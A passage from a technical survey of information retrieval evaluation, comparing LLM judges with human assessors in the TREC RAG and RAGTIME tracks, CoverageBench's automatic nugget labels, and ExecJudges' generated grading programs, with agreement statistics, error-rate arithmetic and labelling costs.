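|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 172 | 73 | 57 | 27 |
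| UMBRELA | 108 | 115 | 77 | 33 |

Across these queries, assessors and UMBRELA both gave the top grade to 263 passages. UMBRELA gave it to another 384 that the assessors graded one level lower. Different readings of the query explain some of the disagreement. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a page on recycling batteries and light bulbs, and the assessor graded it 0. No query had a second assessor, so the study can't show how much of this disagreement would also occur between two people.

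### How the 2024 track scored written answers

The track revived a method that TREC introduced in 2003 for question answering and used it to score written answers. An assessor lists the nuggets, the individual pieces of information that a good answer might contain, and marks each as "vital" (a good answer must have it) or "okay" (nice to have). The assessor then checks every answer against the list. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supports.

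*The Great Nugget Recall* describes AutoNuggetizer, which does all of this with GPT-4o:

1. It goes through the passages graded 1 or higher and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets, each at most 12 words long.
2. It marks each nugget vital or okay and keeps the 20 most important.
3. For each answer, it decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, list all 15 nuggets for the query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". Nine are vital, and three of those overlap: the rulers captured and sold slaves, they waged wars to capture more, and they captured slaves in raids and wars. An answer that mentions the wars could earn credit three times, which would inflate its score as duplicate intents do.

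Assessors also made nugget lists. For 20 queries they wrote the nuggets themselves, which took about 2.5 hours per query. For each of 36 others, they edited 30 draft nuggets from AutoNuggetizer, which took about an hour. At those rates, covering all 301 queries would take about 750 hours of writing or 300 hours of editing. The assessors then matched the nuggets to the answers of 45 runs by hand, which took more than 600 decisions per query.

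### Agreement on runs and on single queries

As reported in the first section, the fully automatic method ranked the runs almost as people did (τ = 0.887), but τ within single queries averaged only 0.490. The human evaluation used edited nuggets, matched by hand.

Agreement improved when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only did the matching. The average τ within single queries rose to 0.662, so the share of run pairs ranked in opposite orders fell from about 25% to 17%. Agreement on the overall ranking of runs stayed high.

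Editing the nuggets is not the only reason agreement was higher with the hybrid method. The assessors and the model used the same edited list in that method, so they could not disagree about what a good answer contains. The assessors also chose the passages from which GPT-4o extracted nuggets, while UMBRELA chose them in the fully automatic method. Neither figure has a human benchmark, because no two assessors wrote nuggets for the same query, so two people working independently might not reach 0.662 either.

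Editing may also have pulled the assessors towards GPT-4o's choices. The fully automatic method's τ for runs was 0.887 against edited nuggets and 0.727 against nuggets that people wrote from scratch. Part of the drop comes from having only 20 queries in the second comparison, since τ was 0.826 on 20 of the queries with edited nuggets. The remaining gap of about 0.1 could mean that assessors stay close to a draft once they have seen it. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) considers edited nuggets still traceable to an LLM and therefore unsuitable for testing how much a system could gain by predicting them.

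### Why choosing the nuggets is harder than finding them

GPT-4o was fairly good at matching nuggets, a narrow task in which it sees both the nugget and the answer. If only full support counts as a match, the published shares imply that GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on about 85% of decisions about edited nuggets, with κ around 0.65. κ was about the same for nuggets that people wrote from scratch. When GPT-4o credited an answer with an edited nugget, the assessor agreed about 88% of the time.

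GPT-4o missed about a third of the nuggets that assessors credited. It labelled 19% of cases "partial support", compared with 7% for the assessors, and partial support earns no credit in the main score. This strictness lowers the scores but doesn't necessarily change the order of the runs.

There is no single right way to choose nuggets. In RAGTIME, another TREC track, systems write reports from news in four languages. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of getting nuggets. In a dry run, assessors highlighted useful passages and LLMs turned them into nuggets, which produced an average of 146 per request. In the main round, assessors read the documents, noted the facts and wrote the nuggets themselves without LLMs, which produced an average of 16 per request.

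A report of 2,000 characters can't hold 146 facts, so somebody has to decide which ones matter, and that depends on the reader as well as the subject. RAGTIME's organisers gave 11 of their 50 problem statements two descriptions of the person asking, because an archaeologist planning fieldwork and a tourist would need different facts about the same ruins.

Choosing the wrong nugget also does more damage than a mistaken match. The edited lists in the 2024 RAG track had about 14 nuggets per query, of which eight or nine were vital, so each vital nugget was worth about 12 points out of 100. If a match is mistaken, one run loses those points. Leaving out a nugget that separates good answers from weaker ones affects the comparison of all 45 runs on that query, and accurate matching can't correct it. The effects of such omissions tend to even out over many queries, which helps explain why the ranking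 of runs stays similar despite them.

The same division applies to any intent-level evaluation. Writing the list of intents corresponds to choosing nuggets, and checking a page against the list corresponds to matching. BloomIntent uses LLMs for both.

### TREC 2025: long requests in parts

The 2025 RAG track replaced short queries with 105 "narratives", requests of two or three sentences. The organisers generated these automatically from clusters of related queries because writing them by hand would have been too cumbersome (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). One narrative covers the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports.

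The organisers then split each narrative into sub-narratives. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano drafted up to ten, the larger GPT-4.1 rewrote the list to remove overlap, and people reviewed and edited the result. The sports narrative has nine sub-narratives, including "Athlete compensation issues" and "Inclusion in sports". NIST assessors graded each passage by counting the sub-narratives it covers.

| Grade | Meaning |
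|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated to the narrative |
| 1 | Related, but only in general terms |
| 2 | Covers one sub-narrative |
| 3 | Covers two or three |
| 4 | Covers four or more |

This gives assessors something concrete to check, but the grade doesn't record which sub-narratives the passage covers. Ten passages that all discuss athletes' pay and the business of sport would each get a 3, and a run that returned them would score as well as one whose ten passages together covered all nine parts. The old TREC diversity task avoided this problem by keeping a label for every subtopic, and CoverageBench later labeled documents in TREC collections against nuggets.

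For written answers, the track does measure coverage. Assessors or GPT-4.1 assign each nugget to a sub-narrative, and an answer covers a sub-narrative if it fully supports at least one of its nuggets. This standard is easy to meet, since a single fact about college athletes could cover "Athlete compensation issues". Under fully manual matching, the best run covered 70% of the sub-narratives but only 39% of the vital nuggets.

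### Human and automatic scores in 2025

The assessors chose which narratives to judge and had time for only 22 of the 105. An ensemble of LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also graded the passages for those 22. The overview publishes both sets of scores for 46 retrieval runs. The human and automatic rankings of the runs by nDCG over the top 30 results have a τ of about 0.92, above the usual 0.9 minimum.

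The agreement is much weaker among the strongest runs. Human and automatic labels put the same nine runs at the top, with the same two leading. But they order 11 of the 36 pairs among those nine differently, a τ of about 0.39. The human order is also uncertain, because the nine runs' human scores lie within 0.05 of each other and are based on 22 narratives. Automatic labels could identify the leading group here, but not a reliable order within it. The overview also reports more disagreement on single narratives than on whole runs, as in 2024.

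GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors in matching nuggets to answers in 2024, but GPT-4.1 was more lenient than they were in 2025. That year, the assessors and GPT-4.1 matched the same edited nuggets to the answers of 20 runs. The average share of vital nuggets found in the answers was 0.25 according to the assessors and 0.34 according to GPT-4.1, which scored every run higher than the assessors did. The newer model may be more generous, or the assessors may have become stricter, but either way a correction based on the 2024 results would have moved the 2025 scores further from the assessors'.

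For the vital-nugget score, run rankings came closest to the manual ones when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4.1 did only the matching. For sub-narrative coverage, human editing brought scores for single narratives closer to the manual ones, but run rankings agreed slightly better with the manual rankings when AutoNuggetizer wrote the nuggets from passages that people had graded. The exact wording of the nugget list probably matters less for coverage, because a sub-narrative needs only one supported nugget to count as covered.

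### The relevance judgment task

In 2025 the track also invited teams to submit labels instead of rankings. NIST received 36 sets from five groups and compared them with the assessors' grades on the 22 narratives. Some of the results are below.

| Labels from | Same grade as assessor | κ |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b with sub-narratives, medium reasoning | 34% | 0.21 |
| A Johns Hopkins University run | 32% | 0.01 |
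| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 with sub-narratives | 29% | 0.10 |
| The organisers' ensemble | 27% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 0.15 |

The best set of labels matched the assessor's about a third of the time. The Johns Hopkins run had the second-highest raw agreement, but its κ is almost zero, which can happen when a labeller gives nearly every passage the same grade.

These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The scale has five grades, and a passage moves from 3 to 4 when it covers a fourth sub-narrative, so two careful readers could easily differ by one grade. The overview doesn't report weighted κ, which would count a one-grade difference as a smaller disagreement than a larger one, or human–human agreement for comparison.

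The organisers ran several LLM judges both with and without the list of sub-narratives, which writes out the intents. In ten such comparisons, going by the names of the runs, the list raised κ five times and lowered it five times. The largest gain was from 0.16 to 0.21. The list tells a model which parts to look for, but it doesn't help the model decide whether a passage explains each part or only mentions it.

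On the same 22 narratives, the ensemble's κ was 0.18 and the τ for runs was 0.92. Rahmani and colleagues found a similar gap.

### Generated questions as nuggets

A better generator might narrow the gap if the choice of nuggets is the weak point. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Walden and colleagues (2026) built one for RAGTIME and for NeuCLIR, an earlier TREC track on cross-language search. Its nuggets are questions rather than statements, and each question has one or more accepted answers. If one document gives the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another gives it as 93 metres, they would produce two statements but only one question, "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?", with two correct answers. This removes the kind of duplication in the list about African rulers.

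The pipeline has three stages:

1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarises each retrieved document and writes one to six question–answer pairs from the summary.
2. A small model finds questions that look alike, and an LLM confirms which of them are paraphrases. The pipeline merges those and removes implausible answers.
3. LLMs rate most of 19 qualities of each question, such as clarity and fit with the reader's background. A classifier trained on human-written nuggets combines the ratings, and the pipeline keeps the top 20.

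Li and colleagues scored 59 RAGTIME runs on 16 requests, once with these nuggets and once with human ones, using the same automatic matching for both. The two rankings had a τ of 0.734. This agreement depended on the last stage, selection. When they instead picked 20 nuggets at random from the same candidates, τ fell to 0.591. Picking the nuggets that came up most often in the documents gave 0.541, so a fact that many documents repeat is evidently not always one that a reader needs.

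DoGMaTiQ's τ against fully manual scoring, in which people both wrote and matched the nuggets, was 0.505. Human nuggets with automatic matching reached only 0.578, so most of the disagreement on this track came from the matching rather than the nuggets. This is the opposite of the 2024 pattern.

Matching is harder in RAGTIME, though. A nugget counts only if the sentence containing it also has a citation that supports it, so the judge has to check a source document as well as the report. An LLM also supplied 7,961 of the 25,032 citation judgments in the human reference, because of an error in distributing the work. The 2024 result that matching is the easy part probably applies to checking whether an answer contains a fact, but not to everything an evaluator might want to check at the same time.

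Weak systems did not seem to inflate DoGMaTiQ's agreement with human nuggets. Clarke and Dietz had found a τ of only 0.51 among the top 20 retrieval runs of 2024, so Li and colleagues repeated their own comparison on 12 priority runs, one chosen by each team, and got a τ of 0.748. This check is less strict than Clarke and Dietz's because the 12 runs were not necessarily the best.

Li and colleagues report that, with DoGMaTiQ, scores for single requests still vary widely between generated and human nuggets. They attribute this to the subjective choice of what matters. They publish no average τ within requests to compare with 0.490 or 0.662. For one NeuCLIR request, about a meteorite that fell near Murchison in Australia, only two of the ten human nuggets had a clear counterpart among the generated ones. The assessors wanted to know how heavy the meteorite was, while the nearest generated question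 was how many ancient dust particles researchers had extracted from it. Both questions are reasonable, but a report could easily answer only one of them.

### Nuggets that people choose

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) has people choose the nuggets and an LLM do the matching. She argues against having people correct an LLM's draft, as the TREC assessors did, because people tend to accept an answer they have already seen. In her prototype, the expert acts before the LLM suggests anything.

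The expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights or notes what matters. In one example, the expert highlights a sentence about Mexico's avocado industry and notes that the fruit's popularity has led to more crime. The LLM may only turn the note into a clear question, which the expert can edit. The expert marks the nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The tool then shows which answers the LLM would match to the nugget, with quotations, so the expert can reword it before use if it is too broad or too narrow.

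The last step addresses a weakness in the TREC procedures, where assessors fixed the nuggets before they could see how an LLM would apply them. But an expert who keeps adjusting nuggets while seeing their effect on the systems' scores could unintentionally do so until their preferred system scores highest. Hiding the systems' names reduces this risk.

An expert who starts from the systems' answers will also probably leave a need off the list if no system mentions it, because nothing on the screen would bring it to mind. TREC's assessors worked from the retrieved documents, which contain much more than the answers do.

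Dietz presents a working tool but no agreement figures, so we don't know whether it would raise τ within single queries above 0.662. Measuring that properly would require at least two experts to build lists independently for the same queries. Without that comparison, a team can't tell whether a low score on one query reflects a bad answer or one expert's idea of a good answer.

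## CoverageBench: 686,576 automatic judgments of documents against nuggets

In the RAG and RAGTIME tracks, people and LLMs matched nuggets to the answers that systems wrote. A team can rarely reuse those labels, because the next system will write different answers. CoverageBench, a benchmark that Samuel, Yates and colleagues released in 2026, instead records which nuggets each judged document contains, so a team can score any new ranking of those documents without further judging. These are intent-level labels, with nuggets in place of intents.

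In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Martin and colleagues fed the results of 15 retrieval set-ups to four report-writing programs. The more nuggets the retrieved documents covered, the more the finished reports tended to contain. The link was weaker for programs that searched repeatedly, since they could partly make up for poor retrieval.

### Seven collections with different kinds of nugget

CoverageBench has 334 topics from seven existing collections. Its nuggets and labels come from very different places.

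| Collection | What counts as a nugget | Who or what made the labels |
|---|---|---|
| NeuCLIR 2024 | Questions with accepted answers | People |
| RAG 2024 | Facts from the track's nugget lists | LLM |
| RAGTIME 2025 | Questions with accepted answers | LLM |
| Fair Ranking 2022 | World regions and levels of popularity | People's relevance labels, combined with data about each document |
| CAsT 2020 | Turns in a conversation | People, extended by an LLM |
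| CRUX (two collections) | Sub-questions generated from human-written news summaries | LLM |

The nuggets for a Fair Ranking topic on architecture include "South America" and "low popularity", so subtopic recall in that collection measures how varied the results are. In RAGTIME, it measures how many specific facts the results contain. An average over all seven collections mixes these two quantities.

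### Counting the RAGTIME labels

The largest labelling job was for RAGTIME. For each of 22,344 pooled documents, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, a yes/no question about each nugget. This produced 686,576 judgments, of which 38,108 (5.6%) were positive.

The 686,576 judgments come to about 31 per document, but Lawrie and colleagues give an average of 16 nugget questions per request, which would make roughly 357,000 judgments. Many nuggets accept any of several answers, so the higher count may come from asking about each answer separately, but this is a guess.

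Collecting the labels by hand would be impractical. At the 10 to 27 seconds per decision that Song and Qi's students needed, 686,576 judgments would take one person 1 to 2.5 years of full-time work. The documents are also in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, so the work would need readers of all four languages or good translations. *Search for Coverage* (2026) reports 7,049 human nugget labels for 19 topics in NeuCLIR 2024, which is about 1% of the RAGTIME total.

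### What the validation tested

For RAG 2024, the researchers compared the LLM's labels with human relevance judgments. Precision, the share of the LLM's positive labels that were correct, was 69%. Recall, the share of human positives that the LLM found, was 90%. Both figures measure only whether the LLM identified relevant documents, not whether it matched them to the right nuggets. If a document explains how African rulers captured slaves and the LLM credits it with a nugget about wars instead, the comparison still counts the label as correct.

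The 69% is not a usable estimate of the nugget labels' precision, which could be higher or lower. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of document–nugget pairs, with independent errors, a completely irrelevant document has a 25% chance of receiving at least one of a topic's 14 nuggets (1 − 0.98¹⁴). Many irrelevant documents would then be labeled relevant even though few individual judgments were wrong. Conversely, a relevant document could have one correct nugget and three wrong ones and still count as correct.

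The RAGTIME check comes closer to the nugget labels. Its human labels come from the track's assessment of written reports, in which assessors recorded whether a cited document supported a sentence and which nuggets the sentence mentioned. Llama's recall against these labels was 72%. The researchers examined 60 apparent misses and found that only 17 were real misses.

These numbers imply a much higher recall. Llama found 72 of every 100 human positives and missed 28. If 17 in 60 misses are real, about 8 of the 28 were true positives and the other 20 were errors in the human labels. Recall is then 72 / (72 + 8) = 90%.

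This estimate assumes that the 60 cases were a random sample of the misses, that the reviewers judged them correctly, and that the 72 pairs on which Llama and the human labels agreed were all true positives. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 86% to 93%. A bigger assumption is that the human positives are typical. They come from documents that report-writing systems cited, which probably state the nugget more plainly than other documents in the pool, so recall on the rest may be lower.

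The check can't measure precision. An assessor who confirmed one nugget in a document did not necessarily reject the others, so the human labels contain few reliable negatives. CAsT has the same limitation. There the expanded labels recovered 86 of the 153 documents (56%) that the original collection treated as correct, and when the researchers read the rest, they found that almost all were not relevant. Reviewing apparent misses can raise measured recall, but it can't reveal pairs that the model wrongly accepted.

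### Rare positives make small error rates expensive

As with GPT-4's labels on TREC-Robust, false positives do the most harm when few items are truly positive. As a hypothetical example, suppose 4% of 10,000 document–nugget pairs are truly positive, and a judge has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

| | Judge: contains nugget | Judge: doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains nugget | 360 | 40 | 400 |
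| Doesn't | 192 | 9,408 | 9,600 |
| Total | 552 | 9,448 | 10,000 |

The judge's precision is 360 / 552 = 65%, so about a third of its positive labels are wrong, although it is right on 97.7% of all pairs.

Several common measures hide this. The next table compares the same judge with a useless one that rejects every pair.

| Measure | Judge in the example | Judge that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
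| Accuracy | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.74 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 65% | Undefined |

AC1 again barely separates a useful judge from a useless one, although *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) prefers it to κ. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the judge's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives. This average separates useful judges from useless ones well and doesn't change with the share of positives, so it is a good way to choose a judge. For the same reason, a team can't tell from it that a third of the positive labels are wrong.

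Literature screening is a real case with similar proportions. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) tabulates the results of several models on about 4,500 articles, of which 172 belonged in a systematic review. A 70-billion-parameter model wrongly accepted only 1.9% of the irrelevant articles, but its precision was 36%, partly because it found just 47 of the 172 relevant ones. Even with 90% recall, its precision would have been only 65%.

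CoverageBench's false-positive rate can't be calculated from its share of positive labels. At 90% recall, all the combinations below would produce about 38,108 positives in 686,576 judgments.

| False-positive rate | Pairs truly positive | Precision | Wrong labels among the 38,108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.6% | 92% | About 3,200 |
| 1% | 5.1% | 83% | About 6,500 |
| 2% | 4.0% | 65% | About 13,200 |
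| 4% | 1.8% | 29% | About 27,000 |

Some indirect evidence suggests that the rate is not negligible. Lawrie and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to score reports against the same assessors' nuggets. Every multilingual run the model scored got higher nugget coverage from it than from the human assessment, often more than twice as high (0.498 against 0.227 for one run). The model and human rankings of the runs had a τ of 0.549. The task differs from CoverageBench's because it also involved checking citations, and the model was more generous about those too. The direction of the error can also change, as it did between the 2024 and 2025 RAG tracks.

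### From wrong labels to wrong scores

False positives distort coverage scores more than misses do, because subtopic recall credits a nugget if even one document in the top 20 is labeled as containing it. If none of the 20 documents contains a nugget, a judge with a 2% false-positive rate still has a 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% chance of crediting it. If three documents contain the nugget and the judge misses each with a probability of 10%, the chance of missing all three is only 0.1%. Both figures assume independent errors.

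At those rates, a system whose top 20 results truly cover 49% of the nuggets would score about 66%. The six baseline set-ups that CoverageBench tested on RAGTIME scored between 66% and 77%. Nobody knows whether those scores contain an error of this size.

The rate may also be higher near the top of a ranking, which is the only part that gets scored. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B accepted very many non-relevant documents and had particular trouble with those that traditional search systems ranked highly. Such documents are often on the right subject but don't contain the answer. That model is much smaller than the one CoverageBench used, so its error rate doesn't apply here, but larger models also find these documents hard to judge.

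Label errors can also change the order of systems. *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) shows that precision still ranks two systems correctly when their labels have equal error rates. This result doesn't extend to subtopic recall, which combines many labels into one yes-or-no decision for each subtopic.

Suppose a topic has 16 nuggets. System A's top 20 documents cover ten of them, each with a single document, and system B's cover nine, each with five documents. If the judge has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on both systems, it would credit each with about 11.3 nuggets on average, and A's lead would disappear. A loses some nuggets because it has no second document when the judge misses the first, and B gains slightly more from false positives because it has more uncovered nuggets.

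Error rates that differ between systems are a worse problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying one shared correction to two systems can bias the comparison if the judge errs differently on each. The judge could plausibly do so in CoverageBench, whose baselines include both keyword search and embedding models, which find documents by similarity of meaning. The two methods return different kinds of near-misses, and a judge may find one kind more convincing.

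Goldberg and colleagues also give an example from eBay, where an apparent improvement in search results from 0.626 to 0.639 was statistically significant (p = 0.011). An in-house expert rechecked 143 labels and found that the paid assessors had been right on 73% of relevant items and 80% of non-relevant ones. After correction for these errors, the p-value was 0.841. That is probably too high, because the calculation treats the uncertainty about error rates as independent for the two periods, although both corrections used the same 143 labels. If the assessors' error rates were the same in both periods, most of that uncertainty would cancel out, but a single pooled check can't show whether they were.

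Missed positives matter mainly when systems perform similarly. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (2024) removed positives from a fully labelled collection and measured how closely the resulting system rankings matched the original. About 20% of the positives were enough to reach a τ of roughly 0.8 for clearly different pairs of systems, while pairs without a significant difference needed nearly all of them.

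The ranking of CoverageBench's baselines can depend heavily on the collection. An embedding model followed by a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results, had the best subtopic recall of the six set-ups on NeuCLIR (0.839), which has human nugget labels. The same combination had the worst on RAGTIME (0.660), which has LLM labels. The rankings of the six set-ups on the two collections are nearly uncorrelated (τ = 0.07). The reranker also lowered the ordinary relevance score on RAGTIME, so it may be a poor fit for those documents. But without checked nugget labels, a team can't tell how much of the reversal comes from the LLM judge.

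### What a direct validation would sample

A direct test would have people judge individual document–nugget pairs without seeing the model's answer. The CRUX collections come closest to having one. For *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025), crowd workers gave 226 ratings, from 0 to 5, of how well passages answered particular sub-questions, and these were compared with the LLM's ratings. But all the passages were already known to be relevant, so the test provides little evidence of how often the model accepts irrelevant ones.

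The first part of the sample should come from the 38,108 positives. Reading a random 400 of them would measure precision to within about five percentage points. A random sample of the negatives is much less efficient because, at the invented rates above, 1,000 of them would contain only about four missed nuggets, too few to estimate recall well.

RAGTIME's assessors have already graded pooled documents as very valuable, valuable, topical or irrelevant. A team could use these grades to sample more negatives from the valuable documents, where misses are more likely, and then reweight the results to match the true proportions. It could also use them to decide which positives to check first, starting with nuggets credited to documents that an assessor called irrelevant.

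Lee and colleagues also recommend doing more of the human checks where the judge's errors add the most uncertainty. When positives are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. In the example with 4% true positives, checking 1,000 truly negative pairs would still leave an uncertainty of about one percentage point either way in the estimated share of positives. The uncertainty from checking 1,000 truly positive pairs would be less than a tenth of a point.

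To support comparisons, the sample also needs enough pairs from the top 20 results of each type of system to show whether error rates differ between types. Two people should read some of the same pairs so the team can compare the judge's errors with ordinary human disagreement. Even at 2.6 minutes per pair, the time Song and Qi's students took for a whole document, reading 1,400 pairs would take about 61 hours.

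A team with more money could have people check every positive label. At 10 to 27 seconds each, the 38,108 positives would take 106 to 286 hours, compared with thousands of hours for the full set. This would remove most of the false positives but would not recover the nuggets that the model missed.

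## ExecJudges: one generated program per topic instead of one model call per document

CoverageBench needed a separate model judgment for every document–nugget pair, so each new document increases the cost. In ExecJudges, the method from *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, an LLM writes three short programs for each topic, and the programs then grade any number of documents without another model call. The labels are ordinary relevance labels on TREC topics, but a topic with a written description resembles an intent, so the reported costs give some idea of what the method would cost for intents.

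### What a label costs in 2026

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* page gives these rates in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Tokens the model reads | Tokens the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

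Customers who can wait for their results pay half these rates.

The simplest way to label is pointwise judging, which uses one model call per document. If the instructions, query and passage take 600 tokens and the grade takes ten, a thousand labels would cost $1.30 with Sonnet 5.5 and 6.5 cents with Haiku 5.5. Any reasoning before the grade would add to this, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

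Listwise judging puts many documents into one call, so a team pays for the instructions only once per list. ExecJudges gave Sonnet 5.5 up to 100 passages at a time, along with 16 example labels for the topic. A thousand labels cost about $0.60 for short passages and $2.00 for longer documents.

Both methods cost more as the number of documents grows. Writing the three programs costs $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, whether they grade ten documents or 10,000.

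### How a program grades a passage

Claude Opus 5.5 writes the programs. Its prompt contains the topic, the official grade definitions and the usual share of documents at each grade. It also contains a few graded passages from three other topics and five ungraded ones from the topic in question. On TREC's Deep Learning collections, each program answers four yes-or-no questions about every passage:

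1. Is it about the specific subject of the query?
2. Does it contain at least part of the answer?
3. Does it state the exact answer?
4. Is it mainly about the query?

A fixed formula turns the answers into a grade. A passage on another subject gets 0, and one on the right subject without an answer gets 1. A passage gets 3 if it states the exact answer and is mainly about the query. All other passages get 2.

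For the example query "when was the salvation army founded", one program looks for the organisation's name and for a sentence that combines a word for founding with the year 1865 or 1878. It also estimates how much of the passage is unrelated to the query.

The first passage says William Booth founded the Salvation Army in London's East End in 1865. All three programs give it 3, as the NIST assessor did. The second says the name came into use in 1878. It contains the right name and one of the listed years, but the program finds no statement about the founding. The three programs give it 1, 0 and 1. ExecJudges averages the grades and rounds down, so 0.67 becomes 0, which is also the NIST grade.

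The two years are written into the program, so Opus 5.5 had to know the answer or find it in the sample passages. If it had used a wrong year, the program would probably have rejected passages that gave the correct year.

Rounding down also means that a passage gets the top grade only if all three programs give it that grade. The researchers chose this rule because single programs graded too generously on the development collections. But on TREC-COVID, a collection of medical abstracts, single programs were too strict, and rounding to the nearest grade would have raised α from 0.51 to 0.58.

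Each program is about 70 lines long and relies mostly on matching words and phrases. It takes a few milliseconds per passage and gives the same grade every time, and anyone can look up the rule behind a grade.

### When the programs are cheaper

The researchers also published what the listwise Sonnet judge cost per topic in their own tests.

| Collection | Programs, no labels | Sonnet 5.5, no labels | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet 5.5, 16 labels |
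|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019–2023 (five collections) | $0.17–0.18 | $0.05–0.09 | $0.20–0.23 | $0.06–0.10 |
| Robust 2004 | $0.23 | $0.32 | $0.31 | $0.46 |
| TREC-COVID | $0.23 | $0.23 | $0.49 | $0.34 |

On all five Deep Learning collections, the judge cost at most about half as much as the programs. The programs become cheaper above about 350 short passages per topic ($0.21 / $0.0006) or about 200 longer documents. The 2019 to 2021 collections have a little over 200 judged passages per topic, so Sonnet would be cheaper even for the whole pool.

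The break-even point is much higher against Haiku 5.5, which costs a twentieth as much per token as Sonnet 5.5. If Haiku used the same number of tokens, the programs would become cheaper only at about 7,000 short passages. The researchers tested Haiku with one passage per call and don't report its cost. Without labels, its α was lower than the programs' by 0.11 on the 2019 collection and 0.07 on the 2021 one, and the two were too close to separate on the 2020 one. The case for the programs is therefore better agreement than Haiku and a lower price than Sonnet on large pools.

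### Agreement with NIST assessors

The next table gives ordinal α against the NIST labels.

| Collection | Programs, no labels | Sonnet 5.5, no labels | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet 5.5, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Deep Learning 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Deep Learning 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
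| Deep Learning 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Robust 2004 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Some of these figures come from separate single runs, for which the researchers treat differences below 0.04 as ties.

Without labels, the programs matched Sonnet on the first three collections, but the researchers had developed the prompts on the 2019 and 2020 collections and changed the method after seeing the 2021 results. On the other four collections, the programs tied with the listwise judge on one and trailed it on three, by 0.05 to 0.17. They also did significantly worse than a pointwise Sonnet judge on the 2022 collection.

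The programs did worst on Robust 2004 and TREC-COVID, which have longer documents and detailed topic descriptions. Only 3.5% of the documents tested in Robust 2004 were relevant. Intents also have written descriptions and few relevant documents, so results on these two collections probably better predict how the programs would do on intents.

Newer models have improved agreement only slightly. On the same 5,950 passages from the 2020 collection, with yes/no labels, GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt reached an α of 0.53 and Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.56. Much of the remaining gap may come from differences between assessors. On the 2019 collection, Sonnet's yes/no α was 0.46, near the top of the range of κ (0.28 to 0.47) that Parry and colleagues found between people on that collection. The passages and the statistics differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a judge can't get much closer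 to an assessor without knowing something about how that assessor grades.

### What a few labels per topic add

A few labels give the programs that information. In a variant called ExecJudges-L, Opus 5.5 also sees some of the topic's passages with their NIST grades and must write general rules that would produce those grades.

With 16 labels per topic, α rose by 0.10 to 0.17 on the 2019 to 2021 collections. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade, which added 0.05 to 0.10. Going from 12 labels to 16 added at most 0.02. Sonnet's α rose less with the same 16 labels, by 0.04 to 0.08 on the Deep Learning collections.

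With 16 labels, the programs reached an α of 0.70 on yes/no labels in the 2019 collection, well above the agreement Parry and colleagues found between people. This is probably because the programs learned where one assessor drew the line between grades. That helps extend the assessor's labels to more documents, but it doesn't make the labels a better guide to what searchers want, because another assessor might have drawn the line elsewhere.

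The choice of passages also matters more than their number. The researchers picked an equal number from each grade, which requires knowing the grades in advance. When they instead used the three passages that a keyword search ranked highest, α hardly changed. Even 64 passages chosen this way helped less than 16 spread evenly over the grades.

Labels can make the generated programs worse if too few of them are relevant. In one test, only about five of the 64 labels per topic were relevant. Programs written with these labels agreed with NIST less than programs written with none (α of 0.33 against 0.50 on yes/no labels), because they accepted too few passages. Most documents are irrelevant to any one intent, so a small random sample of labels would have the same problem. A team could have an LLM judge suggest likely candidates for each grade and ask a person to check them, but the researchers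 didn't test this.

Labels may also help less when the searcher's need is already written out. On Robust 2004 and TREC-COVID, where topics include descriptions, 16 labels made no measurable difference to Sonnet. A judge that reads a written intent may likewise gain little from examples, in which case the team could use its human labels to correct the total score, as Amazon's PRECISE method does.

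### Training a classifier for each topic

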